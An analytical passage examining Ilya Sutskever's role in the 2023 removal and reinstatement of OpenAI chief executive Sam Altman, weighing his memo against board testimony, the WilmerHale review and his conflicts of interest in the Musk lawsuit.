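The directors talked for weeks, then went from signing to announcing Altman's removal in about a day. Altman joined the noon call from a Las Vegas hotel, where he was getting ready to watch a Formula 1 race. Sutskever told him that the announcement was about to go out, and Altman asked how he could help, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a retelling of Karen Hao's book in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志.

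That call was the closest Altman came to a hearing, and it took place after the directors had signed. They had not asked him to respond to the memo's accusations beforehand, and as far as Sutskever knew, they had not interviewed the people who could have confirmed them.

The board did almost nothing to prepare anyone else. According to Brockman, the management team, except for Murati, learned of the removal only after Altman did. Microsoft heard minutes before the public. The announcement gave no example of what Altman had done, so employees who asked their managers for a reason heard only its phrase about his candour.

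The Information reported that at a staff meeting on the Friday Altman was removed, an employee asked Sutskever whether removing people behind closed doors was a good way to govern such an important company. Sutskever agreed that there was "a not ideal element to it" but maintained that the board had done its duty to the nonprofit's mission.

### Why the directors moved quickly and in secret

Toner explained on the podcast that the directors thought that if Altman got any hint of what they were considering, he would do everything he could to undermine the board and stop them before they could vote. They therefore told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers.

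Sutskever gave much the same reason for not sending Altman the memo, saying Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". The two accounts are not fully independent, because he and Toner had discussed Altman that autumn. But Toner also had her own grounds. According to The Verge Today, her video testimony at the trial described Altman's "resistance" to board oversight and his "manipulation" of board processes. A director who believed that would not have expected an ordinary board process to work, because giving notice, circulating papers and inviting Altman to reply would have given him time to influence the other directors.

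The directors removed Altman on Friday, and by Tuesday night he had an agreement to return, which suggests they were right about how much support he could raise. Secrecy kept him from using that support before the vote but not afterwards, and the directors had no plan for what to do when he used it.

Secrecy also justifies some of the omissions much better than others. Word of an interview with Kwon or Diane Yoon could have reached Altman within hours. But the directors could have taken other steps without alerting him. They could have privately written a fuller explanation for the staff and considered what to do if Brockman resigned, as he did that evening. They could also have agreed on what to tell Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and called him an hour before the announcement.

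The directors did have a reason to keep the explanation short, since so much of the evidence came from Murati and they had just made her interim chief executive. Appointing her was also risky. They told her on Thursday night, and within days she was working to bring Altman back. *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report by 凤凰网科技 based on Bloomberg's coverage, cites Toner's deposition, in which she said that Murati had been watching which way the wind was blowing without realising that she was the one who decided it. Toner presumably meant this as a criticism of Murati, but it also applies to the plan. If the outcome depended on Murati, the directors needed to know before they signed whether she would defend the decision in public.

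The directors might have done better to suspend Altman. Boards often put a chief executive on leave while an outside firm investigates an accusation. Suspension would have removed his authority at once, which addressed the worry about interference, and the directors could then have questioned him and his colleagues openly. Employees might still have revolted, but an inquiry would have been easier to defend than a final decision with no stated grounds.

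It is unclear which legal advice Sutskever considered poor. Toner's remark shows that the directors had lawyers before the vote, so he may have meant advice on how to carry out the removal. Lawyers often tell a company to say as little as possible about why it dismissed someone, because the person can sue over any reason it gives. Such advice would have protected the directors in court but badly damaged their standing with the staff. He may equally have meant the advice they got over the weekend.

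### A year of thought and no plan

Sutskever called the process rushed even though he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had spent that year on whether Altman should go, and apparently very little of it on how to remove him. He had not thought a removal feasible, so he had no reason to draft an announcement or work out who would take over. When the votes became available in 2023, he firmly believed Altman should go but had not prepared for the removal.

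The other three directors had much less time to deliberate before they voted. They had their own worries about Altman, but Sutskever had kept his year of reflection from them and brought them his charges only that autumn.

His long-held certainty may have made the haste worse. He no longer needed convincing, so he was not the director most likely to ask for more interviews. He also could not discuss a removal openly with colleagues, which made it hard for him to judge how they would react.

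Sutskever misjudged how employees would react to Altman's removal. Eddy read him a line from Hagey's article that said he was astonished by their reaction and had expected them to cheer. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says he had not expected cheering but had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". When Eddy asked why, he answered, "That's what I thought."

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed the letter threatening to leave, according to 凤凰网科技. Some of their reasons had nothing to do with Altman's honesty. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the removal put that sale in doubt. Many employees also wanted to keep working for Altman. Sutskever perhaps assumed that other people would find the removal as understandable as he did, but they had not read his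 memo.

### What changed over the weekend

At a meeting after the removal, the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not come back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent with the mission. He thought she had put it even more directly.

Toner was right that OpenAI's mission did not require the company to survive whatever happened. Its stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

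Toner was also answering people who were pressing her to resign. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that a company lawyer had suggested the directors could be in breach of their duties if the company fell apart, which Toner complained was an intimidation tactic. She believed the directors owed their duty to the mission first.

Sutskever partly accepted Toner's principle. He told Eddy that he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but that at the time his answer was "definitely" no. He did not remember how he had reacted to Toner's remark. It may have helped turn him against the rest of the board, but he did not testify that it had.

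His answer had a strong argument behind it in this situation, though he did not spell it out in the released testimony. OpenAI's collapse would not have stopped the work or handed it to a more careful project. Most of the staff were threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could overrule him. Nadella told the jury that Microsoft was a for-profit company whose responsibility was to its shareholders, Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports. For someone who doubted that Altman should control AGI, his move to Microsoft was arguably worse than his return to OpenAI under new directors.

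Sutskever's own work was also at risk. He helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on technical ways to keep extremely powerful AI safe and under control, and he told jurors that it was doing "the most important work for the long term". The team could not easily have continued if the rest of OpenAI's staff had left.

During the same weekend, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that Toner told the others about the proposal on a board call, though he did not know which side had approached the other. The directors then had a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever was "very unhappy" with the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended very quickly.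 According to Reuters, he confirmed at the trial that they had taken place.

By Sunday night, Sutskever's board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider most of the staff did not want. Sutskever's friends opposed the board. The Wall Street Journal reported at the time that Brockman's wife, Anna, had wept and pleaded with Sutskever at the office to change his mind. He had officiated at the couple's wedding.

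On Monday 20 November, less than three days after he had fired Altman on the video call, Sutskever posted on X that he deeply regretted his "participation in the board's actions", had never meant to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite the company. He also signed the employees' letter. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported both facts in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* by 10:45 a.m. Eastern time that day.

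In their letter, the employees told the directors that "you have never provided any written evidence" for their allegations, despite executives' many requests for specific facts. Sutskever signed it even though he had written 52 pages of evidence himself. He could have answered the complaint by releasing the memo, but that would have exposed Murati, whose name was first on the letter. The employees also demanded that every director resign, including Sutskever.

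Sutskever's change of side did not bring Altman back by itself. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so a vote to reinstate Altman also needed at least two of the three independent directors. But those directors had lost the support of the only board member who worked at OpenAI and the only one the researchers knew well. After that, they could hardly claim that people inside the company who knew the facts supported the removal.

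### Would OpenAI really have been destroyed?

Sutskever told the jury that he backed Altman's return because he felt that without it "the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). He had testified at the deposition that he was not worried about losing his own shares.

His fear was reasonable by Monday. A mass threat to resign is often partly a bluff, because people who quit together still have to find jobs separately. Nadella removed that difficulty by guaranteeing a job to anyone at OpenAI who wanted one. Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, publicly offered to match their full pay. Fortune (2023) concluded that the threatened loss of staff ended the attempt to remove Altman.

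Murati agrees with Sutskever. 凤凰网科技 reports that she told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would very probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned. She saw the crisis firsthand as interim chief executive. But she also worked to bring him back and helped create the risk of collapse, so she has a reason to remember his return as necessary.

On the podcast, Toner said employees had been told they could have either Altman back at once, with no accountability and a board to his liking, or the destruction of the company. She disputed that these were the only two options. The final agreement partly supports her view, since the directors won concessions by holding out for another day and a half after Sutskever gave way. But they were still negotiating over how Altman would return, and nobody has shown that OpenAI could have kept most of its staff without him.

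Sutskever may therefore have been right that the company would not survive without Altman, but wrong if he thought it had to give in immediately. His public statements do not make clear whether he was willing to negotiate the terms.

### What was the "Hail Mary"?

Sutskever used the phrase "Hail Mary" at the trial, and reporters connected it to different events. In American football, a Hail Mary is a long, desperate pass thrown in the last seconds by a team about to lose. If he meant the removal, he was saying he had known from the start that it would probably fail.

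Sutskever was almost certainly referring to his support for Altman's return when he said, "It was a Hail Mary." Piedmont Exedra reports that a lawyer asked him why he had changed his mind, and that he described his concern that the instability would destroy OpenAI before using the phrase. Observer also applies it to his call for Altman's reinstatement. ABC7 News mentions it just after reporting his year of concerns about Altman, but says only that he was describing "the situation", which is too vague to contradict the other two reports.

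The phrase also fits the reversal better than the removal. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about Altman's removal, so on the Friday he had little reason to see it as a desperate last attempt. By Monday he thought OpenAI was about to be lost. The phrase suggests he saw Altman's return as a long shot at saving the company, not as a solution he was pleased with.

### What did he regret?

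In his post of 20 November, Sutskever expressed regret for taking part in the board's actions and for the harm to the company, but he did not say that Altman had been honest or that the directors had misjudged him. The employee letter he signed the same day was also mostly about the board's conduct. The employees attacked "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" and told the directors they were not competent to oversee OpenAI. Sutskever could agree with nearly all of that and still believe everything in his memo. He later made a milder version of the same criticism when he complained that the board was inexperienced.

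In his 2025 testimony, Sutskever criticised the process as rushed and reliant on secondhand knowledge, but he did not withdraw his accusation that Altman had lied. In 2026 he told the jury that he had voted to fire Altman because of longstanding concerns about his truthfulness and management style. He said he then supported Altman's return because of the danger to the company, and did not cite a better opinion of Altman as a reason.

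He may have had real doubts about Altman's guilt on that Monday and recovered his confidence later. He had just watched nearly everyone he worked with take Altman's side, and he has admitted that he was once surer of the GPT-4 Turbo story than he should have been. His short post does not rule this out. But he had held his opinion of Altman for a year or more, and nobody is known to have given him new evidence about Altman's honesty over that weekend. He did learn how the staff would react and how little the directors had prepared for it.

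Sutskever might also have regretted the decision without changing his mind about Altman, because whether to fire a chief executive depends on more than whether the accusations are true. If he had known on Thursday that nine in ten employees would threaten to leave, he could have refused to sign while still thinking Altman unfit to run OpenAI.

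## Do other witnesses and the 2024 investigation support the memo?

Toner and McCauley voted with Sutskever to remove Altman, and both told the jury in recorded depositions that they had lost trust in him. Their testimony resembles the memo's opening charge. But both had received the memo and talked with Sutskever before they voted, so their testimony independently supports the memo only where they describe something they learned some other way.

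### What the directors knew without Sutskever

*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’ in trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner as saying that there was "no one single cause" and that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. In a longer version of her answer, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she then mentioned concerns that two members of Altman's inner management team, almost certainly Sutskever and Murati, had raised with the board. Toner therefore distinguished the directors' complaints from what the executives had told them. She also mentioned "his manipulation of board processes", but it is unclear from the quotation whether this was the directors' complaint or the executives'.

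Toner's clearest example is the release of ChatGPT. She testified that she found out about it from screenshots on Twitter, according to live coverage by Field and a colleague at The Verge. In the Slashdot version, she first heard of it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Altman did not tell her in either version. She said she was not surprised because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things." She concluded that Altman was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

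Zilis made the same complaint, and she did not get it from Sutskever, because she had left the board months before he wrote the memo. She is hardly neutral, since she has ties to Musk, whose lawyers represented her at the trial. But Toner had no such ties and remembered the release in much the same way.

Zilis also objected to a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company that had no official product and in which Altman and Brockman had both invested. She said the idea "felt super out of left field". The two men had disclosed their investments to the board, so her complaint concerns judgement and conflicts of interest and does not support a charge of lying.

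The table sorts the directors' main complaints by where their information came from.

| Complaint | How the directors knew | Did it depend on Sutskever or Murati? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman did not tell the board about ChatGPT's release | Toner learned of it from Twitter or through another director | No |
| Altman said a safety committee had approved three GPT-4 features when it had approved one | Toner found out later | Apparently not |
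| Altman did not tell the board about an unapproved test of GPT-4 in India | Unclear | Apparently not |
| Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | Unclear | Apparently not |
| Altman lied to executives and set them against one another | Sutskever and Murati told them | Yes |
| Other people at OpenAI were copying Altman's dishonesty | People at the company told them | Probably, at least in part |

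The complaint about the GPT-4 features is the best separate support for the memo, because Altman told the directors something specific about safety approvals that was wrong. In the other three complaints that do not seem to depend on Sutskever or Murati, he left something out. The board's phrase "not consistently candid" describes these omissions well. Altman may have thought the directors did not need to know about a product launch, or about a fund he said he did not profit from, but they could not supervise him if he decided that for himself.

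None of the four is about Altman setting executives against one another. If the directors had their own evidence for that charge, it has not become public.

Toner made a more serious accusation on the TED AI Show podcast in 2024. She said that after her article about OpenAI and Anthropic appeared, Altman lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. If so, he was misleading the board about who should oversee him. But Sutskever was one of the directors Altman talked to about removing her, so the others may have needed Sutskever's account to work out what Altman had been telling people.

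Most of these events happened well before autumn 2023, and the three independent directors had not tried to dismiss Altman over them. They may have found his conduct tolerable until Sutskever came to them, but they also never had a majority without Sutskever's vote, so their inaction is weak evidence of what they thought.

### What the directors took from Sutskever and Murati

McCauley had been on the board since November 2018. Piedmont Exedra reports her testimony that the directors had "buckets of concerns" about Altman: his resistance to oversight, his lies, and what senior leaders were telling them. She said his behaviour led to "repeated crisis events" and that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe what he told them.

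McCauley could testify directly to her own loss of trust, but she was less able to testify about life inside OpenAI, where she did not work. She said the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) almost certainly refers to the same testimony. McCauley was passing on what people at the company had told the directors, and Sutskever and Murati are the only two whose complaints to the board are known in any detail. Unless other employees told her the same thing, her remark repeats the memo's charge rather than confirming it.

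The close match between Toner's list and McCauley's is also weaker evidence than it seems. Toner called "a pattern of behavior" "a phrase we used", so the directors had evidently settled on that description together. Two people who have spent weeks agreeing on the reasons for a decision will naturally give similar reasons later. Both also gave up their seats over the removal and have an interest in showing that it was justified.

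Murati also spoke with the directors herself, and Field quotes Toner's testimony that these conversations were "a significant factor in our decision to fire Sam". Toner said Murati showed no interest in telling her own team this. Toner also testified that Sutskever's and Murati's concerns had materially advanced those the board already had. This testimony is good evidence that the memo was persuasive, but it does not make the memo's claims about Murati's dealings with Altman any more likely to be true.

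When lawyers asked whether Altman had been candid with her by autumn 2023, Murati said "Not always", according to Dupré. She also testified that after his return he still put off decisions and told people what they wanted to hear. She had nevertheless wanted him back, partly because she thought the directors had not followed a trustworthy process.

Molo tried to persuade the jury with the number of Altman's critics. He told Altman that seven former OpenAI officials had called him untrustworthy (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). The seven probably include Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had shared information with one another before the removal, so those four judgments of Altman's character rested on far fewer than four separate sets of facts.

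Musk's side also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofits and paid him $1,500 an hour. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said no board could accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe, but he did not know whether those assumptions were true. Murati's testimony supports the assumption that Altman made a false statement but seems to contradict the assumption that there was no safety review.

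### How Altman answered

Molo began his cross-examination of Altman by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman replied, "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government, or "I think so", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). When Molo put it to him that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman said, "I have heard people say that." Molo then asked whether he had misled people in business. Altman said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Molo said that was not his question and asked it again. Altman answered, "I do not think so."

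Altman's caution is weak evidence of whether he was honest. If he had said that he always told the truth, Molo would have produced a counterexample, so even an honest witness would have been wise to hedge.

Altman would not accept that the directors had fired him for lying, and told the jury, "I feel badly for the misunderstandings." Lopatto (2026) reports his testimony that the directors would tell him at the time only that he had not been consistently candid, and refused to explain why. He said he was completely shocked. This part of his account is easy to believe, since the public announcement was just as vague.

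Molo raised one example that does not depend on Sutskever, Murati or the old board. In 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI. He did not mention his indirect interest through Y Combinator, which he later confirmed in court. His answer was accurate if he meant shares in his own name, and he has repeatedly said that he has no direct stake. But the senators got an incomplete picture of his finances, much as the directors did when he did not tell them that he owned the Startup Fund.

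### What Taylor and Nadella said

Altman's strongest endorsement at the trial came from Bret Taylor, who has chaired OpenAI's board since Altman's return. "He's been forthright with me and the other board members," Taylor said, according to WIRED. He also said Altman had built up OpenAI beyond his expectations. As an example of good conduct, Taylor said Altman recused himself from approving OpenAI's 2024 deal with Reddit because he owns a stake in the site, though he did step in to "bring down the temperature" when the negotiations seemed to be heading for a lawsuit.

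Taylor is well placed to describe how Altman treats the current board, and he has had much longer to observe Altman than the few weeks Sutskever spent putting the memo together. But he was not a director during the events in the memo, so he cannot say what Altman told Murati about a safety review or Pachocki about his job. He also chairs OpenAI, which Musk was suing, and had helped decide to keep Altman as chief executive.

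Taylor's testimony counts most against the idea that Altman cannot deal honestly with any board. If Taylor is right, Altman either changed after 2023 or got on better with directors he trusted. Having lost his job for a lack of candour, he had good reason to keep his next board well informed. Murati's testimony that he kept telling people what they wanted to hear does not contradict Taylor's, because she was describing how he managed the company and Taylor was describing how he treated its directors.

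Microsoft's Satya Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour behind the firing. Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial* quotes him as saying that the board's phrase "just didn't sort of suffice" for a company so deeply tied to OpenAI. He wanted the directors to tell him "what are the incidents or what is the detail behind it", but he got no such detail. He called the affair "amateur city". According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he thought there may have been some "jealousies".

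Nadella criticized the directors' explanation but did not claim to know whether Altman had been candid with them. He guessed that jealousy was what they had not told him about. He also sided with Altman during the crisis, and Microsoft was a defendant in the case.

Even so, the directors' silence needs explaining, because people with a convincing example usually give it. They had reason to protect Murati, but they could have told Nadella about ChatGPT, the Startup Fund or the GPT-4 features without exposing her. The India test involved his own company. On the Sunday after the removal, they issued another statement, which blamed Altman's "lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" and again cited no specific incident.

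The directors were more open with Murati. Early on Monday 20 November, she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. They evidently had reasons they could explain in private, but chose not to give them to the investor whose support Altman most needed. Withholding them was a serious mistake if the directors wanted the removal to last, but it does not suggest that they had no evidence.

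### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, as a special committee of the new board, oversaw the investigation that the old directors had secured when Altman returned. They interviewed several law firms and chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie B. Levin of WilmerHale, according to an update from OpenAI (2023). The committee hired the firm on 8 December 2023, and OpenAI announced the investigation's outcome on 8 March 2024.

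OpenAI says that in those three months the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted "dozens" of interviews with members of the old board, its advisers, executives and other witnesses. The lawyers looked at management and governance problems that had been raised with the old board, as well as others they identified themselves. They almost certainly considered the memo, the longest known document raising such problems with the board, though OpenAI's summary does not mention it.

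WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman had led to the removal. It concluded that the directors had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen it would destabilise the company. They had acted quickly, without warning the people most affected, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The committee recommended that the board endorse his return, and the board expressed full confidence in him and Brockman.

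Taylor told reporters that the review also concluded that the old board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). This finding is important to the reputations of Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, but the published summary does not include it.

It is doubtful that WilmerHale wrote a report. OODA Loop says the lawyers submitted one that OpenAI did not publish, but Farrow and Marantz reported in the New Yorker two years later that the firm never produced a written report. OpenAI's wording fits their account better. OpenAI refers to a "review", a "record" and "findings", and says the firm briefed the committee several times, but does not mention a report. Journalists covering the announcement probably used the word "report" loosely.

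If there was no report, the public summary released by the committee is the fullest account of the findings available to outsiders. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board as law firm’s review rips*, attributed the summary's conclusions directly to WilmerHale, as most readers would. But outsiders can't check whether the lawyers found something that the committee left out, or how the lawyers would have worded the findings. Zilis testified that her biggest concern about the aftermath was that, in her view, the firm did not tell the public what had really happened.

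The committee's independence is also open to question. Altman testified that one of his main conditions for returning was a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me". Nadella acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, though he described this input as suggestions. Altman therefore had a strong position in the negotiations that gave Taylor and Summers their seats, even though they were to investigate him. But the departing directors also had a say in choosing them, and an outside firm carried out the investigation.

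In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever neither endorsed nor criticized the investigation. He confirmed that the investigators had interviewed him and said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence. When Eddy asked about the investigation's integrity, he said he was "too removed from those procedures". She asked if that meant he could not evaluate it one way or the other, and he said, "Correct."

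### Where the review and the memo agree and conflict

| Subject | Sutskever's position | WilmerHale's finding, as summarised by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's honesty | He showed a "consistent pattern of lying" | Trust broke down; no published finding on whether he lied |
| Management | He undermined executives and set them against one another | The directors thought removal would ease "internal management challenges" |
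| Safety | His conduct was not conducive to safe AGI | The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security |
| Process | Rushed, he said in 2025 | Hurried, with no full inquiry |
| Removal | Appropriate | Permitted, but not required |

WilmerHale and Sutskever agree most clearly in their criticism of how the board handled Altman's removal. WilmerHale criticised the process in much the same terms that Sutskever used under oath a year and a half later.

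The published findings neither confirm nor contradict the memo's claims about Altman's honesty, since trust can break down because one person lies, because the other is too suspicious, or because both handle a disagreement badly. WilmerHale concluded that the board's announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This means that the directors gave their real reasons, not that they were right that Altman was not candid. It still counts against the theory that they invented a complaint about candour to hide jealousy or some other motive.

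The finding on safety does not necessarily conflict with the memo's section on the Deployment Safety Board or the directors' complaint about the GPT-4 features. A director can be alarmed that the chief executive gave a false account of a safety approval without believing that the product was dangerous. The GPT-4 Turbo episode, as far as it is known, fits that description. Sutskever also had a broader worry about whether such a company could be trusted with AGI. If WilmerHale meant that no safety concern of any kind contributed to the decision, that is hard to reconcile with his testimony, or with McCauley's testimony that the board doubted its oversight just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

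Sutskever and WilmerHale disagree most sharply over what should have followed from Altman's conduct. Sutskever thought it called for termination, while WilmerHale found that it did not require it. The lawyers could have reached that finding even if they believed Altman had misled people, because a board has wide freedom to decide how to deal with a dishonest executive and could choose a warning or closer supervision. Still, the finding is some evidence that they did not find repeated, deliberate lies to the board, which would have been a strong reason to dismiss him.

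D'Angelo's position is harder to reconcile with the memo. He voted to remove Altman and stayed on the board, and in March 2024 Taylor announced that its members had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for OpenAI. By then D'Angelo had seen Sutskever's evidence and knew WilmerHale's findings. He may have decided that the accusations were weaker than he had thought, or he may have believed them but concluded, after nearly the whole staff threatened to leave, that OpenAI was better off with Altman.

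## What interests did Sutskever have, and what did his testimony do in court?

Taylor and Nadella had obvious reasons to defend Altman at the trial, and Sutskever had his own interests. On 11 May 2026 he told the jury that his OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion in November 2025, according to Reuters. At his deposition he had said that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He also ran Safe Superintelligence, which competes with OpenAI.

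| Interest | Did he have it when he wrote the memo? | Which way it might pull him | Where he testified against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shares | Yes | Towards protecting OpenAI and its leaders from Musk | He accused OpenAI's chief executive of a pattern of lying |
| Legal fees that OpenAI was probably paying | No | Towards helping OpenAI | The same accusation |
| Safe Superintelligence | No | Towards damaging a competitor | He supported OpenAI's account of why it needed a for-profit arm |
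| His reputation as the memo's author | No | Towards standing by everything in it | He admitted that he had relied on secondhand knowledge |

### Shares worth $7 billion

At the time of the trial, Sutskever owned roughly 0.8 per cent of OpenAI's for-profit arm, which was worth about $850 billion. WIRED describes him as one of the largest known individual shareholders, though Brockman's stake was about four times as large.

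Musk's lawsuit threatened that wealth. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the nonprofit $150 billion. ABC7 News reported that he also wanted OpenAI to return to a nonprofit structure. That change could have cost shareholders far more than the damages. It is hard to estimate how much Sutskever stood to lose. Gonzalez Rogers called the work of Musk's damages expert "not particularly persuasive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial*.

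Sutskever therefore had a financial reason to speak well of Altman, but he didn't when lawyers asked about Altman's honesty. This makes him more believable than a critic with nothing to lose. By the time of the trial, however, he could not easily have changed his account, because he had confirmed under oath in 2025 that the memo's opening charge was his view when he wrote it. If he had told the jury otherwise, Molo could have confronted him with that answer.

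His actions in 2023 are better evidence that he meant what he wrote. No lawsuit was forcing him to take a position then. He reportedly held $4 billion in vested shares, and he voted to dismiss Altman shortly before a planned sale of employees' shares. He may have underestimated the risk, since he did not expect the staff to feel strongly about the removal. Even so, it is hard to see how he could have hoped to profit from the dismissal.

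His answers about OpenAI's structure call for more caution because they matched his financial interest. He told the jury that the founders had agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm, and he owes his fortune to that decision.

### Legal fees and a rival company

In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had received no legal bills and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers "because I don't know who else it would be". He denied that anyone at OpenAI had told him to hire them, and recalled that his girlfriend at the time had found Agnolucci. He also said he had not discussed the lawsuit with anyone at OpenAI and had last spoken to Altman perhaps ten months or a year earlier.

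Companies commonly pay the legal costs of former directors and officers when a lawsuit concerns their time in the job, so the payments would not be evidence of a deal over his testimony. Agnolucci also didn't behave like a lawyer working for OpenAI. She repeatedly objected to questions from Eddy, OpenAI's own lawyer, and at one point threatened to stop her.

Sutskever had a reason to want OpenAI weakened, since his company, Safe Superintelligence, competes with it for researchers and investors. Safe Superintelligence had raised more than $3 billion at a valuation of $32 billion by late 2025, with Google and Nvidia among its backers, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit*. Sutskever became its chief executive after his co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta. The size of his own holding is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether he had more to gain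 from OpenAI's success or from its troubles.

Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Musk first sued that year, so neither the company nor the legal fees can explain why he wrote the memo in autumn 2023. A critic could more plausibly argue that he had a selfish motive because Pachocki's promotion had just weakened his position at OpenAI.

### The argument that ended the deposition

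Sutskever told Molo that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that the value of that interest had increased since he left. When Molo asked how large it was, Agnolucci told Sutskever not to answer, citing his financial privacy. Molo objected that the amount "clearly goes to the issue of interest and bias". Shortly before the session ended, Molo asked Sutskever whether he had any reason to withhold the details apart from his lawyer's instructions, and Sutskever said no.

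Molo had the better argument, because a jury would reasonably treat a witness with several billion dollars in shares differently from one with $10,000, even though both could truthfully say they have an interest in the company.

The lawyers also argued about the Brockman memo. Molo said that Musk's side had learned only that day that Sutskever had it. Agnolucci said this was false because press reports and one of Molo's own exhibits mentioned the memo. Both may have been partly right, since Molo's team could have known that Sutskever had once sent the memo without knowing that a copy survived.

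Eddy complained that Musk's lawyers had given Sutskever exhibits with highlighted passages, while OpenAI's lawyers received clean copies. Molo agreed that the highlighting was not in the originals. It is unclear whether the memo was among those exhibits. If it was, the highlighting would have drawn Sutskever's attention to the lines Musk's side cared about most, though it could not have changed what he wrote in 2023.

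Agnolucci took back the marked copy of Exhibit 19 before everyone left. The two sides had agreed that the lawyers would return any other copies within three days, although Eddy wanted to discuss OpenAI's copy first. These precautions help explain why the memo stayed private even after the transcript came out.

### Did Sutskever hand over the Brockman memo and testify again?

On 17 October 2025, Hixson ordered the second deposition and the production of the Brockman memo. *Court in Musk suit orders Sutskever to disclose OpenAI stake* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that he rejected the argument that Sutskever's finances were private. The public knew only that the memo was "self-deleting", Hixson wrote, so Musk's lawyers "had no basis to know" that they could get it. MLex, which quotes this reasoning, mistakenly names Brockman as the memo's author.

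Sutskever offered only to let Musk's lawyers review the memo under strict confidentiality and to sit for a short, narrowly limited video deposition. Musk's side asked the court to begin contempt proceedings, and Sutskever's lawyers called the request "manufactured" and Hixson's order "clearly erroneous". Hixson denied the request on 29 October, as Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Co-Founder Dodges Musk Contempt Bid, For Now*. His earlier order had set no firm deadline, so Sutskever had not missed one. Hixson now gave him until 5 November to comply on both the memo and the deposition, unless Gonzalez Rogers put the order on hold.

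On 31 October she ruled that Hixson "did not act contrary to law" in ordering Sutskever to produce the memo, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025). She also wrote that the board had reviewed the memo before it fired Altman.

No public report appears to confirm that Sutskever met the deadline, but he very probably handed over the memo, because he had lost before both judges and further refusal would have exposed him to the contempt proceedings he had just avoided.

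He probably testified again too. The court papers unsealed in January 2026 apparently included the value of his vested shares at the time of the removal, which Agnolucci had stopped him from giving on 1 October. At the trial he also gave a value for his stake as of November 2025, the month of Hixson's deadline. A second session early that month is the most likely explanation for both figures.

### An hour on the witness stand

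Sutskever testified for about an hour on 11 May 2026, the same day as Nadella and Taylor. WIRED reported that he barely made eye contact with anyone. He seemed dejected about no longer being part of OpenAI, saying, "I felt like I put my life into it." He had turned down an offer of $6 million a year from Google in order to join OpenAI.

Musk's lawyers had asked Gonzalez Rogers to let them treat Sutskever as a hostile witness because of his stake in OpenAI. Lawyers usually can't ask a witness they called leading questions, which suggest the desired answer, unless the judge accepts that the witness is hostile or closely tied to the other side. Gonzalez Rogers refused, but she gave both sides extra leeway because of what she called Sutskever's "unique position".

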